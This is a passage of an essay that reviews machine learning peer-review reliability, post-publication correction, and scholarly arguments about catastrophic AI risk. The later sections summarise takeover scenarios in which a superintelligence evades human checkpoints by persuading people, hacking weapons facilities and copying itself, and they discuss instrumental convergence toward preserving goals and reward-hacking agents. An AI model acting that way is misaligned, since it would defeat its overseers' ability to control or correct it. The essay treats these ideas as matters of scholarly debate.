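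Papers became harder to tell apart by their ratings between 2023 and 2025, which explains the decline better than overworked or careless reviewers do. ICLR used the same form and scale throughout those years. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while reviewers of the same paper came to disagree slightly less (the variance of their ratings fell from 2.27 to 2.05). Ratings of 8, meaning a clear accept, fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent of the total, and by 2025 about six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. When papers are this close together, the same amount of disagreement changes more decisions. The new submissions may have been more alike, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high ratings, and these data are not enough to determine which.

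The sharper drop in 2027 came as the number of reviewed papers more than doubled in a year, the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and the scoring scale shrank from six levels to four. With so few possible averages, 21 per cent of papers in the simulation tied exactly at the cutoff. Arbuzov and colleagues changed these features one at a time and found that fewer reviews and the coarser scale contributed far more to the drop than the increase in noise did. Their 2027 figures come from a snapshot taken on 6 November, so any reviews that arrived later would weaken this result.

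### How much three reviews can establish

Conferences average several reviews because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this helps. If two single reviews have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* reviews has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. For three reviews at *r* = 0.19, it is

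(3 × 0.19) / (1 + 2 × 0.19) = 0.57 / 1.38 ≈ 0.41.

Four reviews at the 2023 correlation of 0.27 would have a reliability of about 0.60.

Adding reviewers improves reliability slowly. At *r* = 0.19, a conference would need about 17 reviews per paper to reach a reliability of 0.8. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewers spent 188 working years on the first round for ICLR 2027, assuming three hours per review. Returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32 per cent by quality from 58.5 to only 60.8 per cent.

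The formula also assumes that reviewers make their errors independently. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. In the model, such a mistake is part of a paper's quality, because quality is defined as whatever independent reviewers have in common. Even a reliability of 1 would therefore establish at most what Longino calls narrow justification.

### What rebuttal and discussion add

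Rebuttal and discussion seem at first sight to correct the low agreement in the first round, which would make it matter less. Arbuzov and colleagues find that among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the rebuttal to 0.33 at the end. Reviewers raised 30 per cent of their ratings and lowered only 1.5 per cent. Reviewers whose first rating was well below their colleagues' were the most likely to raise or lower it. A paper with a single low rating had a 53 per cent chance of acceptance if the reviewer raised that rating, and a 19 per cent chance otherwise.

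A reviewer may raise a rating because the authors have answered an objection, which is the uptake that Longino's account requires. But the reviewer may also be deferring to colleagues, or matching the rating to a decision the area chair has already made. The public scores change in the same way in each case.

Arbuzov and colleagues tested what would happen if reviewers learned nothing. They simulated first-round ratings for papers of known quality, then changed each rating the way real reviewers had changed similar ones. Whether a simulated rating rose depended only on its starting value and its distance from the paper's other ratings. For 2025, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase. But the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent, and the papers that entered the list were on average weaker than the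 ones they displaced. The 2024 data gave nearly the same result.

The simulation shows that agreement after discussion is poor evidence of accuracy, since much of it can arise without anyone learning anything about the paper. It does not show that real rebuttals make decisions worse, because it deliberately leaves out the ways authors correct misunderstandings and improve their papers.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides a more direct check on whether discussion helps, because each committee held its own. If discussion helped reviewers see a paper's real merits, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. This small rise may slightly understate the benefit. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that some authors wrote a full rebuttal only for the copy with the better scores, which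 would have pushed the committees' scores apart.

### Whether final decisions have become less consistent

Final scores do not show the decline that Arbuzov and colleagues found in the first round. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) models the scores that ICLR reviewers settled on after discussion, using 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang estimates that a second committee would have reversed about 20 to 25 per cent of decisions, which is close to the NeurIPS results. With the number of reviewers held at two, the estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But about two thirds of this rise disappeared when the analysis included withdrawn papers, which made up none of the 2017 records and a quarter of the 2025 records. Huang concludes that the data do not show chance playing a growing part in decisions.

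Huang also compared the method with the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which the real committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the papers that reached a decision. The model gave a rate of 24.0 per cent assuming three reviewers per committee and 21.9 per cent assuming four, which was probably the usual number. It therefore seems to overstate committees' consistency. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the four-reviewer figure to 25.7 per cent, close to the real rate. Huang chose several features of the analysis after seeing results and describes it as exploratory.

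The two analyses are compatible, and Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final ratings up to 2025. Either discussion has compensated for weaker first readings, or it has led reviewers to agree without making them more accurate. A duplicate-committee experiment at ICLR could distinguish these possibilities. The public ratings for 2026 and 2027 do not include final scores, so nobody outside the conference can yet tell whether the latest surge in submissions has affected final decisions.

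### Whether a score means the same in every research area

Reviewing could also systematically favour some subjects over others, which is a different problem from inconsistency. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers scoring about 5.0, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6 per cent and the five least successful 6.6 per cent. Comparing extremes exaggerates the difference, and the median gap between two topics at that score in 2026 was about 6 percentage points. Topic still helped to predict acceptance after accounting for score and year, although the statistical evidence was only moderate (p = 0.028 in one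 of the stricter tests).

The differences may be legitimate. Reviewers in one area may score more harshly than those in another, and area chairs may rightly correct for this. Area chairs may also know things about a paper that its score does not reflect.

The study by Xu and colleagues provides no evidence that ICLR treats papers about catastrophic risk either worse or better than others. The only result close to the subject concerns a category for societal issues and fairness, one of the three most disadvantaged areas. But fairness research is a different subject from catastrophic risk, and ICLR used that label only in 2024. Xu and colleagues also caution that the result may partly reflect how vaguely the category was defined.

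### How other fields compare

Other fields do not seem to review research much more reliably than machine learning does. Arbuzov and colleagues collect results from journals and funding agencies. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal review and found an average reliability of 0.34. Huang calculates that the agreement between the NeurIPS 2021 committees implies a reliability of 0.26 to 0.32 for a single reviewer, which is slightly lower, though the studies measure agreement in different ways. The first-round figure of 0.19 for ICLR 2027 is clearly lower.

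Decisions about grants are similarly inconsistent. Two funding agencies' scores for the same 248 proposals had a correlation of 0.592, almost the same as the 0.586 between the NeurIPS committees. A study of 620 successful applications to Australia's main medical research funder found that 59 per cent would sometimes have failed, given how much panel members' scores varied. In another study, two panels assessed the same 65 medical grant proposals and reached a kappa of only 0.23, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The decisions at NeurIPS 2021 have a kappa of about 0.35, calculated by comparing the actual disagreement with the chance rate.

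Discussion has had similar effects elsewhere. The medical panels agreed no better after discussing the proposals than when the researchers averaged the reviewers' scores. In an experiment with panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, discussion made members of the same panel agree more but different panels agree less.

A low correlation also does not prove that reviewers are bad at their work. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that reliability falls when the proposals under review are of similar quality, even if the reviewers are equally skilled. Ratings at ICLR may be bunched together because the submissions are similar in quality. A low correlation still makes an acceptance less informative, whatever its cause.

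Machine learning therefore meets the standard that other fields meet in criticizing their own research, at least up to 2025. The results give an outsider reason to discount any single acceptance or rejection, but not to dismiss the whole system. Authors can also submit rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other conferences and journals, many of them prestigious. Readers can still find errors after publication. Luck also evens out over a career, so a researcher with dozens of accepted papers has very probably impressed many reviewers with the quality of their work.

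### What reviewers judge and what they do not

The meaning of such a record depends on what the reviewers were asked to judge. In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers to consider a paper's quality, clarity, originality and significance. Quality meant that the work was technically sound, with theoretical analysis or experiments to support its claims. Originality meant that the problem or approach was new, and significance meant that others were likely to use the ideas or build on them. The guidelines also asked whether a submission was a complete piece of work or "merely a position paper", so a paper that mainly argued for a view was at a disadvantage.

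On the 2021 form, reviewers assessed the same qualities and also whether the authors had adequately addressed the limitations of their work and its possible negative effects on society. Reviewers could also refer a paper for ethics review, naming concerns such as discrimination, privacy or harmful applications. In the duplicated sample, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

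A conference reviewer assessing a paper on a faster way to train a network has to decide whether the method is new and whether the experiments support the claims. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate when machines will surpass people at most tasks, whether such machines would resist correction, or how governments would respond. Reviewers could scrutinize the reasoning in a paper about those questions, but most authors never submit one. A skeptic can therefore have an excellent publication record without any reviewer having examined their views on catastrophic risk.

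At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers forecast each paper's influence on later research by marking it as either potentially having a major impact or unlikely to have much. Cortes and Lawrence found that among accepted papers, these forecasts had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations over the next seven years. When two committees reviewed the same papers, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with each other.

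## How machine learning corrects errors after publication

Peer review happens once, before publication, and involves only a few people. Conference reviewers often disagree and sometimes miss faulty proofs, so some wrong papers will always be published. A field can still be reliable if its members find these errors later and stop using the flawed results.

Longino's uptake criterion applies to correction after publication at least as much as to peer review, because it concerns the beliefs of a whole community, and most of that community sees a paper only once it is public. Reviewers can reject a bad paper, but other researchers have to try the method, notice that it fails and tell their colleagues. Researchers then have to revise their beliefs, and someone has to correct the published record so that newcomers and outsiders don't accept the old claim. Machine learning researchers seem to be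 much better at revising their beliefs than at correcting the record.

### What conferences do about flawed papers

Large machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no standard way to attach a correction, whereas journal editors can do both. The conferences leave withdrawal to authors, who rarely withdraw a paper even when they admit a mistake. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe these problems in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, which NeurIPS published in its position paper track.

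NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) allows investigations and sanctions for collusion and falsified results, even after publication. The NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026) lets the conference revoke a paper's publication status for an ethics violation or because no author presented it. For honest mistakes, the handbook gives authors a short period after the conference to make minor changes.

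The response to invented references in NeurIPS 2025 papers showed how unsettled error correction is in machine learning. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 100 such references, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. At least 53 accepted papers contained one or more. The article adds that NeurIPS considers such citations grounds for rejection or retraction. But the NeurIPS board, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Machine learning research is not serious research*, said that the errors did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content and announced neither retractions nor corrections.

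Without an official route, critics turn to blogs and social media. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper that claimed to improve on a widely used optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Another researcher found that the paper's authors had tuned the older optimizer badly, which made the new one look better. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it. In another case, a co-author of a method cited nearly 14,000 times said publicly that the results were not reproducible, but readers have to gather this from comments scattered across the internet.

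Arguments on social media favour people with large followings and easily become personal. They also put critics at a disadvantage, since the original paper has passed peer review and the criticism has not. The paper's authors can deny the problem until people lose interest.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal or comes from personal experience, because there is little research on criticism after publication, and that each anecdote probably has another side. Several of them took part in the disputes they describe. One co-author, Francesco Orabona, argued that the main contribution of an award-winning ICML 2023 paper was already eight years old. Their account of the conferences' rules is easier to check than their account of who was right in each dispute.

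### A prize-winning privacy claim

ICML gives its Outstanding Paper awards to "strong representatives of solid theoretical and empirical work", according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022). One of the ten winners that July was *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), a paper on dataset condensation. This technique replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that is nearly as useful for training. Dong and colleagues claimed that condensation also protects the privacy of the original data, with no added drawbacks.

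They tested this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker examines a trained model and guesses which examples were in its training data. If half of the examples were, random guesses are right 50 per cent of the time. The attack advantage is

2 × (success rate − 50 per cent),

so it is 0 for an attacker who does no better than chance and 100 per cent for one who is always right.

Dong and colleagues compared condensation with a crude baseline that keeps a random 1 per cent of the data. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8 per cent against the baseline and about 1 per cent against condensation.

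About ten weeks after the award, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) showed that these numbers came from different tests. The attack on condensation had to classify every example in the full dataset, whereas the attack on the baseline had to classify only the 1 per cent that the model had trained on and an equal number of other examples. The full test is far harder for an attack on the baseline, because it consists almost entirely of discarded examples, which leave no trace in the model. When Carlini and colleagues applied the full test to the baseline, the attack advantage fell to 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.06 per cent (± 1.20) for condensation. The experiment therefore provided no significant evidence that condensation protects privacy better than discarding 99 per cent of the data. Dong and colleagues had mentioned that they varied the attack setting,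 but their comparison depended on that difference.

Carlini and colleagues also disputed that the privacy came without a loss of accuracy. A model trained on condensed data classified 59 per cent of images correctly on a standard test, while the best ordinary models exceeded 96 per cent. An established method, which adds random noise during training, had already reached 64 per cent with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The award-winning paper contained a privacy proof, but the proof assumed that training selects models according to a particular probability distribution. This assumption alone guarantees privacy, so the proof did not show that condensation protects it.

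Other researchers took up the criticism. In a later paper for the security conference NDSS, Zheng and Li called the claimed connection "unfortunately problematic" and proposed new condensation algorithms with formal guarantees. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, compared several related methods and warned that careless testing can create a false sense of privacy. But in January 2026 the official page for Dong and colleagues' paper still carried the original claim, with no correction or link to the rebuttal. A specialist would probably have known about the problem, but an outsider who looked up the prizewinning paper would have seen no warning there.

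### The dispute over model collapse

The dispute over model collapse concerned an assumption rather than an experimental error. AI-generated text is spreading across the internet, so developers will increasingly train new models on the output of older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024) reported that training indiscriminately on such output causes irreversible defects.

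When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare events disappear first. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 examples has about a 37 per cent chance of not including it. A model trained on a sample without the event may never produce it, and then neither will later models that learn only from that model's output. Over many generations, the models' output becomes less varied.

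In the article, the data for each new round combine a share α from the newest model, a share β from the previous round's data and a share γ from the original data. The mathematical argument sets β and γ to zero, so each model learns only from its immediate predecessor. The article also describes an experiment that kept 10 per cent of the original data in every round, where the language model's performance fell only slightly.

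Three months earlier, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had challenged earlier work for making this assumption. They argued that new data accumulate alongside the old, because people do not delete the old internet whenever a new model appears. They trained small language models on short stories for several rounds. Errors increased from round to round when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the previous data.

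They also proved a result for simple linear models. If the first round contributes an error of *c* and each model's output replaces the previous data, every later round adds about the same amount, and the total after *n* rounds is roughly *nc*. If the data accumulate, round *i* contributes only about *c*/*i*², because its output is a shrinking share of the whole. The total is then at most

*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = *c*π²/6 ≈ 1.64*c*,

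however many rounds there are.

The dispute continued. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors in their image models still rose slowly when data accumulated. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) then argued that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

Part of the disagreement was about what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, a measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they saw the same result as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

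Longino's account predicts that people who do not share an assumption will expose it, and that happened here. Critics identified the assumption, tested an alternative and showed how much of the conclusion depended on it. The other side responded with new mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, consider the original assumption unrealistic, but even they describe the disagreement as one about assumptions and methods.

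*Nature* issued a formal correction eight months after publication (Shumailov et al., 2025, *Author Correction*). The printed article had said that α and γ were zero, when it should have said β and γ. The error was in the sentence that stated the disputed assumption, but the correction did not address whether the assumption was realistic. A journal's correction process can fix a formula, but researchers still need a place to debate what the formula means.

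### How errors come to light without official help

Machine learning has other ways of exposing errors, which can be faster than journals. Many researchers publish their code, so critics can rerun their experiments. Standard datasets let rivals test a claim under the same conditions, which is how Carlini and colleagues could recalculate the baseline. They could also post their rebuttal without waiting for an editor. ICLR accepts public comments on submissions, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of every accepted paper.

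Conferences also sometimes reward criticism. In a 2021 paper, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the reported improvements were not real. NeurIPS published the paper and gave it an award. But some of the work they criticised was six years old, and other researchers had been building on it.

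Most errors never attract a critic like this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published papers, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables. It found an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. If that rate applied to the 2025 papers, they would contain about five real mistakes each on average. Many of these would not affect a paper's conclusions, but some might. Automated checking could make finding mistakes much less work, but a conference would still need a way to attach the results to the papers.

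### The proposed refutations track and the changes in 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for peer-reviewed refutations, give them the same prestige as other papers, and link each one to the work it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a criticism was rigorous, important and constructive, and the original authors could respond. The track would accept failed reproductions, as well as papers arguing that sound experiments did not support the conclusions drawn from them.

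One objection to a refutations track is that important refutations already get into the main conferences, as Agarwal's did. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers who don't care about the original paper often see little value in a criticism of it, while those connected with the original may be hostile. Another objection is that the track could encourage petty attacks or publish refutations that are themselves wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that disputed another group's defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. The risk of such errors is a good reason to review refutations carefully, but it is greater on social media, where nobody reviews them.

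No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted a refutations track by December 2026. The closest development is at NeurIPS, which made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 meeting. Joelle Pineau launched the challenge at ICLR in 2018 to encourage researchers to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, acknowledges that the field does not easily reward such work because it values novelty, and says that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

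The new track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and they do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. They must focus mainly on reproducibility, although they can also test whether a finding holds in new settings. They can examine only work published since 2025, so a new study of the 2022 privacy paper would not qualify.

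In 2026, NeurIPS also added a category for negative results to its main track, but warned that it expects the bar to be high. Outside the three largest conferences, the recommender-systems conference RecSys has a reproducibility track. Its *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies that test earlier work on different data or against other baselines, but the track no longer accepts the reflective papers it took the year before.

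### How far the first premise holds

The first premise of the argument from standing, that criticism works within machine learning on the field's own questions, is broadly true. Researchers found serious problems in a prizewinning paper within weeks, and others in the field disputed a prominent claim in *Nature* in detail. Later researchers used these criticisms in their own work, which is the kind of uptake Longino requires.

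But this criticism works unevenly. Someone must have the skill to find an error and be willing to spend months on work that may bring little credit. An outsider therefore has good reason to trust a method that many rival groups have used successfully, but much less reason to trust a recent paper because it won an award or nobody has published a correction.

Criticism also needs a claim definite enough to test. Carlini made this point in 2020 about InstaHide, a privacy method that had won second place in a competition run by Bell Labs. Its inventors called it private without defining privacy, so no critic could prove that an attack had broken it. In most of the successful corrections described here, critics had a dataset, a formula or a stated assumption to examine. Researchers who say in an interview that AI poses no serious danger usually provide none of these, so critics cannot apply the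 skills they use to correct technical papers.

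## Whether arguments against catastrophic AI risk have been formally reviewed

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, reports that hardly any scholarly publications rigorously develop the skeptics' position, despite its wide media coverage. If skeptics submitted their arguments as academic papers, reviewers would ask for definitions and evidence, and opponents could publish replies. Swoboda and colleagues' own paper has since passed review. The journal version appeared online in November 2025 and in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*.

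Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. His affiliation, listed on the paper's first page, is a reason to check the reasoning carefully. Readers can do so because the paper sets out each argument as numbered premises.

Swoboda and colleagues did not attribute their reconstructions of the arguments to anyone, so nobody has accepted the premises as their own, and a skeptic could reasonably say that the reconstructions leave out the best part of the case.

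### The distraction argument

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
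2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, which is not always true. Swoboda and colleagues grant there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

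Some of their own evidence is thin. They rely heavily on a 2023 blog post for the claim that interest in present harms has held steady or grown.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

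Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such effect. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

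A skeptic can reply that the distraction argument is mainly about regulation, not newspaper readers. The *Nature* editorial complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of regulation, and legislatures have limited time to debate AI. Opinions measured just after people read a few headlines are weak evidence about either problem. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by someone worried about AI, nevertheless took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support.

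### The argument from human frailty

Other skeptics say that AI is dangerous only in combination with ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. Swoboda and colleagues give this argument five steps:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
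4. There are already other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The conclusion is that there is little such need.

The first premise is either doubtful or empty. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. If failing to foresee this counts as a frailty, then so does every accident with any technology, and the premise is no longer specific to AI. The last premise is also weak, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. Swoboda and colleagues add that people might be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the risk that at least one of these leading experts must be badly wrong.

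The skeptic's best reply is the weaker claim that the next million dollars should go to better security, testing and liability rules rather than to research on AI takeover. On this view, the general measures would help in many scenarios, including some that involve no superintelligence, whereas takeover research helps only if several uncertain assumptions are true. This position is reasonable, but it needs estimates of costs and benefits, and it does not support spending nothing on takeover scenarios.

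### The checkpoints argument

The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with energy and chips, and so would have reason to preserve humanity.

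Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. An AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include deciding to build a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people can intervene.
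4. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

They think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading AI laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Schmidt himself said that year that AI poses an existential risk, though he was referring to malicious use.

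The argument's conclusion is also too weak to justify the skeptics' confidence, because people who *can* prevent a disaster may still fail to do so.

A skeptic can object that Swoboda and colleagues derive many of a superintelligence's powers from its definition. They define it as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, then infer that it could defeat any safeguard. But if AI improves gradually, people will meet many weaker systems first and can learn from their failures. This objection needs an argument that improvement will be gradual, and there is one in the academic literature.

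### Skepticism in academic journals

Swoboda and colleagues name one exception to the neglect they describe, a paper on AI goals by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. There are others, including an article that the philosopher David Thorstad published in a leading philosophy journal in 2024. The reference list of Swoboda and colleagues' preprint includes a blog post by Thorstad but not this article.

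#### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In the usual example, a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them.

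Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to as well. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might keep a foolish goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it could escape human control. A chess program, for instance, has no information about the world beyond the board.

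*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* thanks reviewers for two journals and Olle Häggström, a mathematician who defends the standard argument. After publication, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* asked for objections on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. A commenter pointed out that most people concerned about the risk think superintelligent AI *could* escape control, not that it definitely would. A co-author of the paper showed uptake of criticism, in Longino's sense, by replying that they had meant "definitely" and that perhaps the argument did not need this.

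In the preprint *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough. If the paperclip machine considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would need a criterion to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal, even though it can reflect as deeply as a person.

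Dung gave a related answer in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the journal *Analysis*. A machine could understand morality perfectly, and even write excellent ethics papers, without caring about it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. But on their view, a machine that called killing wrong and killed anyway would not be making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

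Dung also points out that developers using reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some systems learned to collect points in video games by moving endlessly in circles. He leaves open whether intelligence and goals would remain independent in systems that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks, so Müller and Cannon could still be right about the machines people actually build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a preprint, again challenges the orthogonality thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence is inseparable from values because organisms learn what they need to survive. To refute the thesis, it would have to show that the same is true of intelligence that did not evolve.

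#### Whether dangerous subgoals are common

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the claim of instrumental convergence directly in *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires and keep more options open. As an example of the last tendency, if one door leads to outcome A and another leads to a choice between B and C, and each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will take the second door two times out of three. But Gallow does not find a general tendency towards the other subgoals usually listed, such as self-preservation, and concludes that the results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

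Two more papers in the same journal question other steps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, Häggström's paperclip machine could drop its goal without being irrational. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and whether existing accounts of promotion support the argument for convergence.

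#### Whether AI could improve itself explosively

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the prediction that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that its defenders assume rapid growth without enough support. Research tends to become harder as people use up the easy ideas, the growth of computing power has slowed, and physical limits eventually constrain any method of improvement. Like Andreessen, he asks for extraordinary evidence, but he also explains which claims he finds extraordinary and why.

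This is the support the checkpoints argument needs. It would not settle the matter, because an AI might overpower people without an intelligence explosion if it surpassed them in a few important areas, such as hacking and persuasion. Thorstad's paper does not appear to have received a formal reply.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2024. They offered a mathematical proof that producing human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time required grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Michael Guerzhoy replied in a preprint the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. Real human behaviour has patterns, and particular learning systems are better at finding some patterns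 than others. A proof that leaves this out can show that learning is hard in the worst case without showing that it is hard for people's actual behaviour.

#### How far the claim of neglect holds

Given these papers, the claim of neglect is too strong for philosophy, although a later review partly supports it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found few critical papers and suggest that critics publish elsewhere. But their search required terms such as "existential risk" or "uncontrollable AI", and they kept only papers mainly about existential risk, so they could easily have missed a mathematical paper on the limits of learning.

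Their main complaint is that the literature makes bold predictions without addressing chips, money or politics. They also object that many papers link loss of control to machine consciousness, which is a fair objection because instrumental convergence does not require consciousness.

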